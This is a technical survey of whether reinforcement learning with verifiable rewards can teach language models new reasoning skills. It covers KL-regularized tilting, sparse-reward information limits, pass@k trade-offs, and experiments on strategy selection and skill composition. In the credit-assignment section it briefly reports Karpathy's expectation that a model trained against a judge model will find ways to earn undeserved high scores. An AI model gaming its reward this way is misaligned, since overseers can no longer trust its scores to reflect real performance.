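Sampling comparisons cover only the models people have already trained, most of them small. A proof could in principle cover every training run, however large. Liu (2026) claims to have one in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, and concludes that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". The basic mathematics behind such claims is short, but it is harder to establish whether its assumptions hold in real training.

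### The ideal result of training

Many RLVR recipes maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model. For a single problem, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the base model writes the attempt $y$, $\pi(y)$ the trained model's probability of writing it, and $r(y)$ its reward. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

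The second sum is the KL divergence from the base model, and $\beta$ sets how much it costs. Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The products $\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't sum to 1, but dividing them by their total, $Z$, gives a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

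Training can't change $\beta \log Z$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best possible model is therefore $\pi^*$, an exponential tilt of the base model in which each attempt's probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

With a reward of 1 for correct attempts and 0 for wrong ones, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, write the new success rate as

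$$p' = \frac{p\,a}{1 + p\,(a-1)}, \qquad a = e^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000.

| Success rate before training | After, β = 0.2 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.7% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 95.7% | over 99.99% |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| One in a billion | 0.000015% | 0.0022% | 32.7% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

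(Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so a reward of 10, as in *Tülu 3*, has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 10.)

The claim that RLVR can't create anything comes from the bottom row, where the starting probability is zero and multiplying it by any factor leaves zero. But in the rows above, a solution the base model would write once in a million attempts can become nearly certain if the penalty is small enough.

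The formula also doesn't predict the losses that sampling comparisons found. It multiplies the probability of every correct attempt at a problem by the same factor, so if the base model solves the problem by algebra ten times as often as by drawing a diagram, the ideal trained model does too. No problem's success rate falls, so pass@k can't fall at any $k$. Liu proves a related result for the training process: if each problem had its own model and training followed the exact gradient, no success rate would fall. The losses must therefore come from something the ideal leaves out, such as the limited number of attempts or the weights that all problems share.

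### Finding the first success

The tilt applies to every attempt the model could write, but a training algorithm uses only the attempts it samples. At a success rate of 0.001, a group of 16 attempts contains a success with probability $1-0.999^{16}$, or 1.6%. The other 98.4% of groups provide no training signal, even though the ideal success rate at $\beta = 0.1$ is 96%.

A 95% chance of at least one success would take about 3,000 attempts at this problem, or about 3 million if the success rate were one in a million. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole training run had 5.3 million attempts. If all of them had gone to problems with a one-in-a-million success rate, and the rate had stayed there, about five would have succeeded.

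A group led by Fan Chen proposed the coverage principle in 2025. As *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes it, pretraining prepares a model for reinforcement learning mainly by giving good responses a non-negligible probability. The usual measure of pretraining, the average error in predicting the next token, can be a poor guide to this probability, because a model can predict most tokens well and still be very unlikely to get through the few decisive steps of a solution.

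### One bit per attempt

Even when the model does succeed sometimes, the verifier's result carries little information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For a model with success rate $p$, the average information in a pass or fail is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The average information from a pass/fail reward peaks at 1 bit per attempt when the success rate is 50%, and falls to about 0.011 bits when the rate is 0.1%. At 0.1%, a success provides about 10 bits because it is so unlikely, but 999 in 1,000 attempts fail, and each failure provides only about 0.0014 bits. A demonstration of a correct solution provides at least as much information as a success, without any search.

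The gap widens as attempts get longer. In pretraining, every token provides a signal, whereas a reasoning attempt can run to thousands of tokens before the verifier returns one number. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines on more efficient fine-tuning, estimates that at that length reinforcement learning gets roughly 1,000 times less information per token than supervised training. Generating an attempt is also slower than reading existing text, which *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) counts as a second inefficiency besides the sparse reward.

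Thinking Machines tested one consequence of this using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. Each addition is built from two thin matrices whose width is called the rank, so rank 1 is the smallest possible. A run on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 attempts each could supply at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, while a rank-1 addition to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has about 3 million parameters. If the argument is right, rank 1 should have more than enough capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, it reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. In supervised training on larger datasets, low-rank additions fell behind as they ran out of capacity.

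For comparison, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage in its weights for every token of pretraining text. By that rough estimate, 320,000 bits of storage corresponds to about 100,000 tokens of text, around the length of a novel.

These figures make RLVR look like a poor way to teach a model facts. They are much weaker evidence about skills. The 320,000 bits are a ceiling on what the verifier can reveal, and a model can work out a great deal from a little outside information. The rules of Go fit on a page and each game ends in a win or a loss, yet programs that trained by playing themselves found strategies no one had shown them. (Self-play also keeps the win rate near 50%, where each result carries the most information.)

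### Which steps deserve the credit

A single reward for a whole attempt also doesn't identify which parts of it mattered. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, described this as "sucking supervision through a straw" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He argued that a person who had solved a problem would review the work and decide which parts had gone well, instead of reinforcing every step equally.

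Karpathy is right about a single attempt, but the errors tend to cancel over many attempts. Suppose the model tries a substitution in half of its attempts, and succeeds 60% of the time with it and 40% without it. On average, training raises the probability of the substitution in proportion to that 20-point difference. If a harmless remark appears equally often in successes and failures, training raises its probability about as often as it lowers it, so the average effect is zero.

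Estimating the average difference reliably takes many attempts. With 16 attempts, eight with the substitution and eight without, the measured difference has a standard error of about 24 points, larger than the true difference. With 1,600 attempts, the standard error is 2.4 points. A long attempt contains many such choices, and they all receive the same pass or fail result.

Averaging also can't remove a wasteful step that does no harm. If the model always recovers from a certain wrong turn, taking it doesn't change the chance of success, so an outcome reward doesn't train the model to avoid it.

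Scoring each step would provide more information, but Karpathy points out that there is no obvious way to score a partial solution automatically, whereas matching a final answer is simple. Labs have tried using models as judges, but he expects that a model trained against a judge for long enough will find ways to get undeserved high scores.

### When the useful attempts are missing

Shu and colleagues put an exact price on missing successes in a simplified form of training. They draw a set of attempts from the base model once, have the verifier score them, and then fine-tune on that stored set, giving each attempt a weight that depends on its reward. With the right weights and unlimited data, this leads to the same ideal model as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. With a finite set $S$, any model that can write only the stored attempts falls short of the ideal objective by at least

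$$\beta \log \frac{1}{\pi^*(S)},$$

where $\pi^*(S)$ is the probability that the ideal model would write one of the stored attempts.

On the problem with a success rate of 0.001 and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal model succeeds 95.7% of the time. If every stored attempt is wrong, the set can hold at most the other 4.3% of the ideal model's probability, so the shortfall is at least $0.1 \times \log(1/0.043)$, or about 0.31. The ideal model's advantage over the base model is also about 0.31, so essentially all of it is lost when the set contains no successes, and further passes over the same data can't recover it.

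The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary RLVR, which keeps drawing new attempts from the model as it changes. Shu and colleagues say that one-time sampling falls short when successes are rare but possible because it doesn't refresh its attempts this way. If each round of training reaches its ideal result and the resulting model becomes the reference for the next round, the odds of success are multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$ each round. At $\beta = 0.1$, a one-in-a-million success rate becomes 2.2% after one round and 99.8% after two. ProRL's practice of replacing its reference model has a similar effect.

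### The price of a higher pass@1

Liu's main theorem is about problems that compete for the same probability. Liu treats a model as a mixture of strategies, such as working backwards or setting up an equation. The model picks a strategy with the same probabilities for every problem, and each strategy has a fixed chance of solving each problem. Liu also assumes that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can.

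Under these assumptions, any change that raises pass@1 makes at least one problem harder for the model. The probabilities of the strategies sum to 1, so making one strategy more likely makes another less likely, and the model then solves the problems that need the other strategy less often. Suppose strategy A always solves 70% of the problems and strategy B always solves the other 30%. A base model that uses each half the time has a pass@1 of 50%. If training makes it use A 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 66%, but the success rate on B's problems falls from 50% to 10%. The two models tie at two attempts, and the base model leads from three attempts onward, starting at 87.5% to 78.1%. With 100 attempts, both solve practically everything, so the crossover occurs even though the trained model hasn't lost any ability altogether.

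It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best at something. Liu gives a counterexample with three strategies and three problems:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Problem 2 | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| Problem 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A model that uses A 60% of the time and B 40% solves the three problems with probabilities 96%, 94% and 50%. Switching entirely to C raises the second to 96% and the third to 100%, and leaves the first at 96%.

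A loss on one problem also doesn't guarantee that the pass@k curves cross. To guarantee a crossing, Liu needs a second assumption, that every strategy able to solve the hardest problems has a lower overall success rate than the base model's average. Training by exponential tilt then shifts probability away from those strategies, and the base model must lead once $k$ is large enough. When a generally successful strategy can also solve the hardest problems, the curves needn't cross. In Liu's computer-generated examples, the curves crossed in all 400 cases that met the second assumption and in none of the 400 that didn't.

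The paper's subtitle, "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price", omits these conditions. The most restrictive is that the model can't match its strategy to the problem. A model that learned to recognize which problems need B could solve all of them on the first attempt. Liu also keeps each strategy's success rate fixed, so the model can't get better at carrying out a strategy. Zhou and Li saw that kind of improvement when they supplied openings on Countdown. The theorem, from a single-author preprint, shows how a trade-off can arise, but it doesn't show that real models have to make it.

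### Coverage with a limited number of attempts

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, let the choice of strategy depend on the problem, and find that coverage can rise or fall. In their model, training changes how likely the LLM is to choose each strategy from a fixed library. Their coverage theorem also assumes that a valid strategy always leads to a correct answer, that the training problems don't interfere with one another, and that the KL penalty is almost zero.

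The theorem is easiest to follow with numbers. Take a benchmark on which each model gets 1,024 attempts per problem:

- The base model leads by more than 10 percentage points if training removes every valid strategy on at least 20% of the problems, while the base model succeeds in more than 0.29% of its attempts on at least 95% of them.
- The trained model leads by more than 5 points if the base model succeeds in at most 0.024% of its attempts on at least 20% of the problems, while the trained model succeeds in more than 0.29% of its attempts on at least 95% of them.

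In both cases, coverage depends on how many problems cross the success rate at which 1,024 attempts will probably include a correct solution. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this. Coverage can therefore grow even if the library of strategies doesn't, so a higher pass@1,024 doesn't prove that the model has learned a new strategy.

Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 rose from 34.0% to 51.0%. On AIME 2024, pass@1 also rose, but pass@1,024 fell.

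They also had a language model classify the strategies in each model's 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66, compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7% of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one coding question, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of its 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether these strategies are new. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that it won't appear in any of 16 attempts. For a strategy used 1% of the time, the chance is 85%.

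### Does it follow that nothing new can be learned?

The argument that a model can't learn anything new from verifiable rewards starts from three claims: training moves the model towards a reweighted copy of its base, reweighting can't produce outputs that had no probability, and the verifier scores only attempts the model already makes. The argument also depends on further premises, several of which are false or only sometimes true.

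Language models give every finite text a probability above zero, so no correct solution is strictly impossible for the base model. They compute token probabilities with a softmax function, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total, and an exponential is never zero. (Sampling software can introduce zeros by cutting off unlikely tokens, as Cheng and colleagues' default evaluation settings did.) If "new" meant "previously impossible", even distillation could never teach anything new, because the base model already gave the teacher's solutions some tiny probability. In practice, though, a solution can be too unlikely to find. At a success rate of one in a trillion, 5.3 million attempts would have only about a 0.0005% chance of including a success.

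The tilt formula also depends on the KL penalty. Without the penalty, every model that always succeeds scores equally well, however far it is from the base model. Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning objective had no such term. But removing the penalty doesn't remove the limit on finding successes, since the first attempts still come from the base model, and it may further reduce the variety of solutions. In Cheng and colleagues' model, training without the penalty makes the policy collapse onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

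A stronger objection is that success rates on different problems aren't independent. All problems share the same weights, so a model can become better at a hard problem without ever having solved it. Cheng and colleagues derive how this works in their model. They compare the odds of choosing one strategy over another on a new problem, and find that those odds change by

$$\prod_i \left(\text{change in the same odds on training problem } i\right)^{c_i},$$

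where $c_i$ measures how similar the model's internal representation of the new problem is to that of training problem $i$. Suppose the right strategy for a hard problem has a probability of 0.0001 against a single rival. Only 0.16% of groups of 16 attempts would include it. Now suppose training raises that strategy's odds tenfold on each of ten easier problems, each with a similarity of 0.3. Its odds on the hard problem rise by $10^{10 \times 0.3}$, or 1,000, and its probability becomes about 9%. About 78% of groups would now include it, and the verifier can take over from there.

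Because of this sharing, the base model's success rate on a problem doesn't settle whether training can teach the model to solve it. The model still needs some success on other problems similar enough to help. But if the easier problems favour a strategy that fails on the hard one, training on them makes the right strategy even rarer.

A curriculum uses this deliberately by choosing the order of the problems. A model that gets each step of a four-step problem right 10% of the time would solve the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts. On a problem that needs only one of those steps, 81% of groups of 16 attempts would include at least one success. If practice on such problems raised each step to 90%, the model would solve the full problem 66% of the time. Each stage only makes existing behaviour more likely, but the trained model can reach a solution the original would almost never have written.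 The method needs easier problems that exercise the right steps, and for many hard problems nobody knows what those are.

Partial credit changes the reward instead of the problems. If the verifier also rewards intermediate steps, attempts at the same problem can earn different rewards even when every final answer is wrong, which gives the model something to learn from. Clay and colleagues tried this on a single AIME problem, which their model solved in 3.9% of its attempts before training. Training with a reward for the final answer alone raised that to 10.2%, while training with a judge model that also gave credit for five parts of the known solution raised it to 92.2%. They conclude that the limits people attribute to RLVR come from sparse rewards. But the model could already solve this problem occasionally, and a version they had first trained to avoid the correct answer stayed at 0% even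 with partial credit. The judge also relied on a worked solution, so the training signal contained much more information than a check of the final answer.

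## Training experiments where the model's prior skills are known

What RLVR can teach a model depends heavily on what the model could already do. Nobody can list the prior skills of a publicly released model, since its makers seldom publish the pretraining text. Some researchers therefore invent a task that pretraining can't have covered, fine-tune a model on solutions that use known methods, and only then start reinforcement learning. This lets them compare what the model does afterwards with what they taught it.

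### One problem, two strategies

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, used arithmetic in a finite field, here a number system with only 11 elements in which results wrap around after 10, so that 7 + 5 = 1. Each problem also gives the numbers random new names, which makes it harder for the model to fall back on arithmetic it learned in pretraining. In one problem, 3 is "e2", 4 is "e5", 7 is "e10" and 10 is "e8". The model has to start with e10, add e2, add e8, multiply by e5 and give the result. It can do this in two ways:

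- **Forward:** Start at 7. Adding 3 gives 10. Adding 10 gives 20, which wraps around to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives 36, which wraps around to 3, so the answer is e2.
- **Backward:** Call the result $x$ and undo the steps, last one first. Undoing a multiplication by 4 means multiplying by 3, because 4 × 3 = 12 wraps around to 1. Subtracting 10 and then 3 must lead back to the starting number, so $3x - 13 = 7$. That makes $3x$ equal to 20, or 9 after wrapping, and $x = 3$.

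In what Krishnamurthy and colleagues call an evaluation problem, the model gets the starting number, so forward reasoning is easier. In an inversion problem, the model gets the final result and has to find the starting number, so backward reasoning is easier.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,048 solved problems with two to five steps. Some copies were trained only on forward solutions, some only on backward solutions, and some on a random mixture. All three kinds scored about 80% on new problems of the same length. The researchers then trained each copy with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps, rewarding only the final answer. The table gives accuracy on these longer problems.

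| Strategies taught | Inversion, before → after | Evaluation, before → after | All problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 10.7% → 11.0% | 97.1% → 99.3% | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Backward only | 38.9% → 96.0% | 11.9% → 11.6% | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Both | 27.1% → 94.1% | 64.3% → 97.1% | 47.0% → 95.7% |

The models that knew one strategy levelled off at 50 to 60%, while those that knew both reached at least 95% in all three runs. Within about 40 training steps, the models with both strategies had learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call strategy selection. They use "strategy improvement" for getting better at carrying out a known strategy. The backward-only model improved in this way without strategy selection, rising from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems.

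The single-strategy models stayed near 11% accuracy on the type of problem that didn't suit their strategy. Blind guessing would score 9%, since there are 11 possible answers. A group of eight blind guesses contains a correct one 53% of the time, so a lack of rewards can't explain the failure. But a lucky guess doesn't come from a better method, so rewarding it gives the model nothing useful to repeat.

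Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute most of the mixed models' gain to selection, but their scores allow other ways of dividing it, because selection and improvement each add more points once the other is in place. A model that always chose the right strategy, but carried it out only as well as the single-strategy models did before reinforcement learning, would score about 68%. Selection would then account for 21 of the 49 points gained and improvement for 28. If improvement is counted first, with the model still choosing at random, it adds only about 8 points and selection adds 41.

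The two effects also depend on different training problems. When the reinforcement learning used easy problems with two to five steps, the mixed model still rose from 47% to 60% on harder problems, mainly through better selection. The single-strategy models got slightly worse, and improved only after practice on problems harder than those in the fine-tuning data.

Liu's theorem about pass@1 assumes that a model can't select strategies. Here a small model learned to select them from outcome rewards alone, but not always. With a learning rate five times higher, the mixed model ended at 51 to 54% in three of the four settings tried, about what it would score by using one strategy for everything.

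Selection can also look like the model learning a new habit. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues made 90% of the training problems evaluation problems, the share of forward solutions rose to match. Someone who saw only the outputs might conclude that reinforcement learning favours forward reasoning. The researchers suggest that selection may also explain why habits such as backtracking become more common in models like DeepSeek-R1.

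No model developed a strategy that was missing from its fine-tuning data. This is evidence against the idea that outcome rewards readily produce new methods, but the runs used a small model and a KL penalty, and lasted at most 1,000 steps. The result also applies only to whole strategies. The evidence is more favourable for models learning to combine known operations in new ways.

### Learning to combine known functions

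In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Yuan, Chen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning does teach such combinations. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in that order turns "balloon" into "balon" and then "nolab".

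In the first of two training stages, Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, solved problems that used one function at a time, with the function's definition in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 resulting examples, so it had to remember what each function name meant. In the second stage, they trained it with DAPO on nested functions, showing only the names and basing the reward only on the final string. They then tested it on combinations of functions that were used in the first stage but not in reinforcement learning.

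Training only on single functions (Level 1) raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on nested pairs and near zero on deeper nesting. Training on pairs raised accuracy on new pairs to 64%. It also raised accuracy on chains of three from about 5% to nearly 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although the model had not trained on chains that long.

As a control, Yuan and colleagues used rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs. They repeatedly had the model write solutions and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. This version reached only 15% on pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three. Both methods learn from the model's own successes, but reinforcement learning also makes its failures less likely. This difference may matter because more than half of the first-stage model's failures on chains of three came from ignoring the nesting. After reinforcement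 learning on pairs, that error disappeared, and most of the remaining mistakes were in applying a single function.

The pass@k results are the reverse of the crossover in released models. At Level 5, the model trained on single functions and pairs led the first-stage model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024 attempts. On Levels 1 and 2, where the first-stage model already did well with many attempts, the lead shrank with more attempts. Yuan and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks hide new skills because the base model can already solve too many of their problems.

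They also tested whether the skill carries over to Countdown, the puzzle of reaching a target number by arithmetic. A model fine-tuned on the basics of both tasks solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on nested string functions raised this to 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. Training on single string functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that had never learned the Countdown basics failed completely. The benefit shrank quickly as puzzles used more numbers, and the best model solved only about 6% of those with four.

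### Why the two experiments disagree

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested composition but got a different result. They chained evaluation and inversion problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. One model's fine-tuning data included some two-part chains, with each part a single step long. The other model saw only separate problems. They then trained both models with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The model that had already seen chains improved substantially, while the other didn't improve at all, even though it could solve the parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the result from Yuan and colleagues, who used no composed examples in their first stage.

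The most likely explanation is the difficulty of the first composed problems. Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with pairs, the shortest possible combination. If a model succeeds on only 5% of attempts at these, 56% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one success. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started their second model on problems with at least three parts and up to two steps in each part.

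*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how much a model's prior skills can affect the results of reinforcement learning. On chains of four string functions, a model that went straight to reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. A model that first had supervised training on composed examples rose from about 40% to about 50% during reinforcement learning, with half the training tokens. With only the 11 functions that leave a string's length unchanged, it rose from 48% to 61%. Most of the ability therefore came from the supervised training.

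Yuan and colleagues' model probably wasn't new to composition either. The functions were new to it, but the prompts are short pieces of Python, and a model like Llama 3.1 will have seen many nested function calls in pretraining. The chains of finite-field problems have a less familiar form, and the model given them was smaller and had spent 20 passes over its data imitating solutions in a fixed format. Neither paper tests these explanations directly. One test would be to give Krishnamurthy and colleagues' second model two-part chains at the start of reinforcement learning.

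If this account is right, the experiments are more consistent with each other than their conclusions suggest. Outcome rewards can turn occasional success at combining two skills into a reliable ability that extends to longer chains, but none of these experiments has shown that they can create the ability in a model that never combines skills successfully.

### Practising skills separately or together

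Most of the evidence indicates that training a model on separate skills isn't enough to teach it to combine them. This is inconvenient because a verifier is easier to write for a small task than for a large one. In *OMEGA*'s (2025) mathematics experiments, reinforcement learning on individual skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that needed two of them together. On problems that required a qualitatively new approach, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Yuan and colleagues' model trained on single functions failed in much the same way, and they suggest that *OMEGA* found little composition because its training never rewarded any.

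In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model. They had fine-tuned the model on chains of three string functions, and it scored 4.8% on unseen chains of four. The score rose to 14.8% after 300 steps of reinforcement learning on single functions, and to 42.6% when the 300 steps were on chains of three instead.

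They also removed 8 of the 24 functions from the reinforcement learning data to see how the model could recover them. Adding the functions back individually did little for accuracy on longer chains, but adding back chains that contained them restored much of the lost accuracy. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on unseen chains of three from 22% to 55% when earlier fine-tuning had covered every function, but only from 15% to 36% when it had left out four, even though the reinforcement learning problems included those four.

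The pattern also appears outside string puzzles. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used operations on data structures, the standard ways programs organize information. A single-operation task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on single operations and another on sequences, for the same number of training steps.

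Models trained on separate operations got better at those operations but improved little on sequences of them, while models trained on sequences improved on sequences and usually on separate operations. The difference was larger when a sequence mixed insertions with deletions, and it also appeared in models from the OLMo and Llama families. It was largest on a task where the model had to work along several branches and merge the results. All the models were almost perfect at the separate steps of that task, but the score of the model trained on separate steps fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. The model trained on whole problems did much better, though its score also fell sharply.

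Part of the explanation is that small errors, which barely show when operations are tested separately, add up over a long sequence. A model that gets each operation right 95% of the time, with independent errors, completes 30 in a row 21% of the time. At 99%, it completes them 74% of the time. He and colleagues add that sequences lead to intermediate states that separate exercises may never include. But each sequence contains several operations, so the second copy got more practice at each skill in the same number of training steps, which may explain some of its advantage.

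How well a model learns to solve a problem also depends on how the steps are arranged. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented Countdown solutions as trees, in which each branch is a smaller calculation. The tree for (a + b) × (c − d) is balanced, with one operation on each side, while the tree for a − (b × (c + d)) is right-heavy, with two operations on the right and none on the left. Reinforcement learning produced solutions with more numbers and with tree shapes absent from training, which suggests that the model was reusing smaller calculations. It mastered shallow, balanced trees first, and right-heavy ones remained unreliable even at the same depth. This may be partly because a model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to the first number in a right-heavy expression before writing the rest.

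### How much the model needs to know beforehand

Researchers who fine-tune a public model do not know what it was pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed that uncertainty by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems. The number of arithmetic operations determined each problem's difficulty. In the evaluation, they counted a solution as correct only if its intermediate steps and answer were both right, which excluded lucky guesses.

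Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on these problems but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues found in released models. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve in 128 attempts, raised pass@128 on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, almost none of which the base model could solve, didn't bring the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training on problems that a model usually fails but can solve in repeated attempts.

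This could explain why results on pass@k conflict. Standard mathematics and coding benchmarks resemble text that is common in pretraining data, so coverage has little room to grow. An invented task leaves more room, provided the model sometimes succeeds at it before training. This explanation also fits ProRL's positive results, which were mostly on tasks where the base model was weak.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much a model had seen of a problem's setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, which can change while the calculation stays the same. They pretrained models on one setting at full difficulty and included only a small share of two-operation problems in another. Half of the reinforcement learning problems then used the rare setting. Training failed to extend the model's reasoning to that setting when it made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining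 data, but at 1% it worked even on problems with 20 operations. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 1% can amount to 100 million tokens, and the threshold may be quite different in a larger model.

Zhang and colleagues also tried mid-training, which is further next-token prediction on data similar to the reinforcement learning problems. With total computation held fixed, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

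Clay and colleagues directly changed the starting success rate to test whether pretraining has to make good answers likely enough to sample. One task was the single AIME problem on which they also tried partial credit, and the other was to produce a particular film quotation. For each task, they fine-tuned one copy of the model towards the target and another away from it, and left a third unmodified. They then rewarded all three copies only for complete success.

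| Task and model | Trained towards the target | Unmodified | Trained away from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.6% → 85.9% | 3.9% → 10.2% | 0% → 0% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

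Models that never produced the target before training did not learn to produce it, and those that began at 8% or more all did well. The starting rate alone doesn't explain the results in between. A starting rate of 3.5% on the quotation led to near-perfect performance, while 3.9% on the AIME problem led to only 10.2%. Even that rise is uncertain, since it reflects roughly 5 successes in 128 attempts before training and 13 after. Rewarding correct answers to a mathematics problem may reinforce less that is useful on later attempts, because those answers can come from different reasoning or from luck, whereas every successful quotation contains the same words.

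The zeros in the last column should also be interpreted carefully, because Clay and colleagues had trained those models specifically to avoid the target, which isn't the same as never having learned it. The unmodified Qwen3-8B is the better example of a model that simply doesn't produce the answer.

### From invented tasks to ordinary ones

Invented tasks allow this much control because they have separate parts, exact answers and a difficulty that the experimenter can set. Ordinary reasoning can seldom be divided into such separate parts. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that string functions may not capture it, and suggest studying mathematics, coding and science next. The models are also small, from 100 million to 8 billion parameters. Experiments with different tasks and model families support the general findings that some initial success is necessary and that models need practice at combining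 skills. There is much less evidence for the exact thresholds, such as 1% of pretraining data.

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, applied the idea to ordinary mathematics problems because more of a model's training problems become too easy as it improves. When every attempt at a problem succeeds, the reward gives no signal. The share of such problems reached about 75% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 problems.

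Their remedy is to chain easy problems into harder ones. The first problem might ask for the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. They call this sum X. In the second problem, they replace a number, such as a 1, with Y and add the sentence "Y is 6 less than X". The model must then solve the first problem to find Y before it can solve the second. The answer to the chain is the known answer to the second problem, so the verifier works as before.

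Training on composed problems instead of the same number of original ones raised average accuracy on four sets of competition-style mathematics problems from 16.6% to 18.8% at 4 billion parameters, from 19.1% to 21.6% at 8 billion and from 25.7% to 30.4% at 14 billion. At 30 billion, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 30.1%, but a weak baseline probably accounts for some of the gain, because the 30-billion-parameter model trained on original problems scored lower than its 4-billion-parameter counterpart. At 4 billion parameters, a curriculum that moved from single problems to pairs and then to chains of three reached 26.3%.

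These test sets contain ordinary competition problems, so the higher scores may come from harder practice rather than a new ability to combine problems. Xu and colleagues also compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a version trained with reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. The trained version scored 2.3 points higher on a set of ordinary problems and 6.6 points higher on composed versions of them. Practice on single problems can therefore also help with chains of problems, probably in part because greater reliability on single problems helps at each step of a chain.

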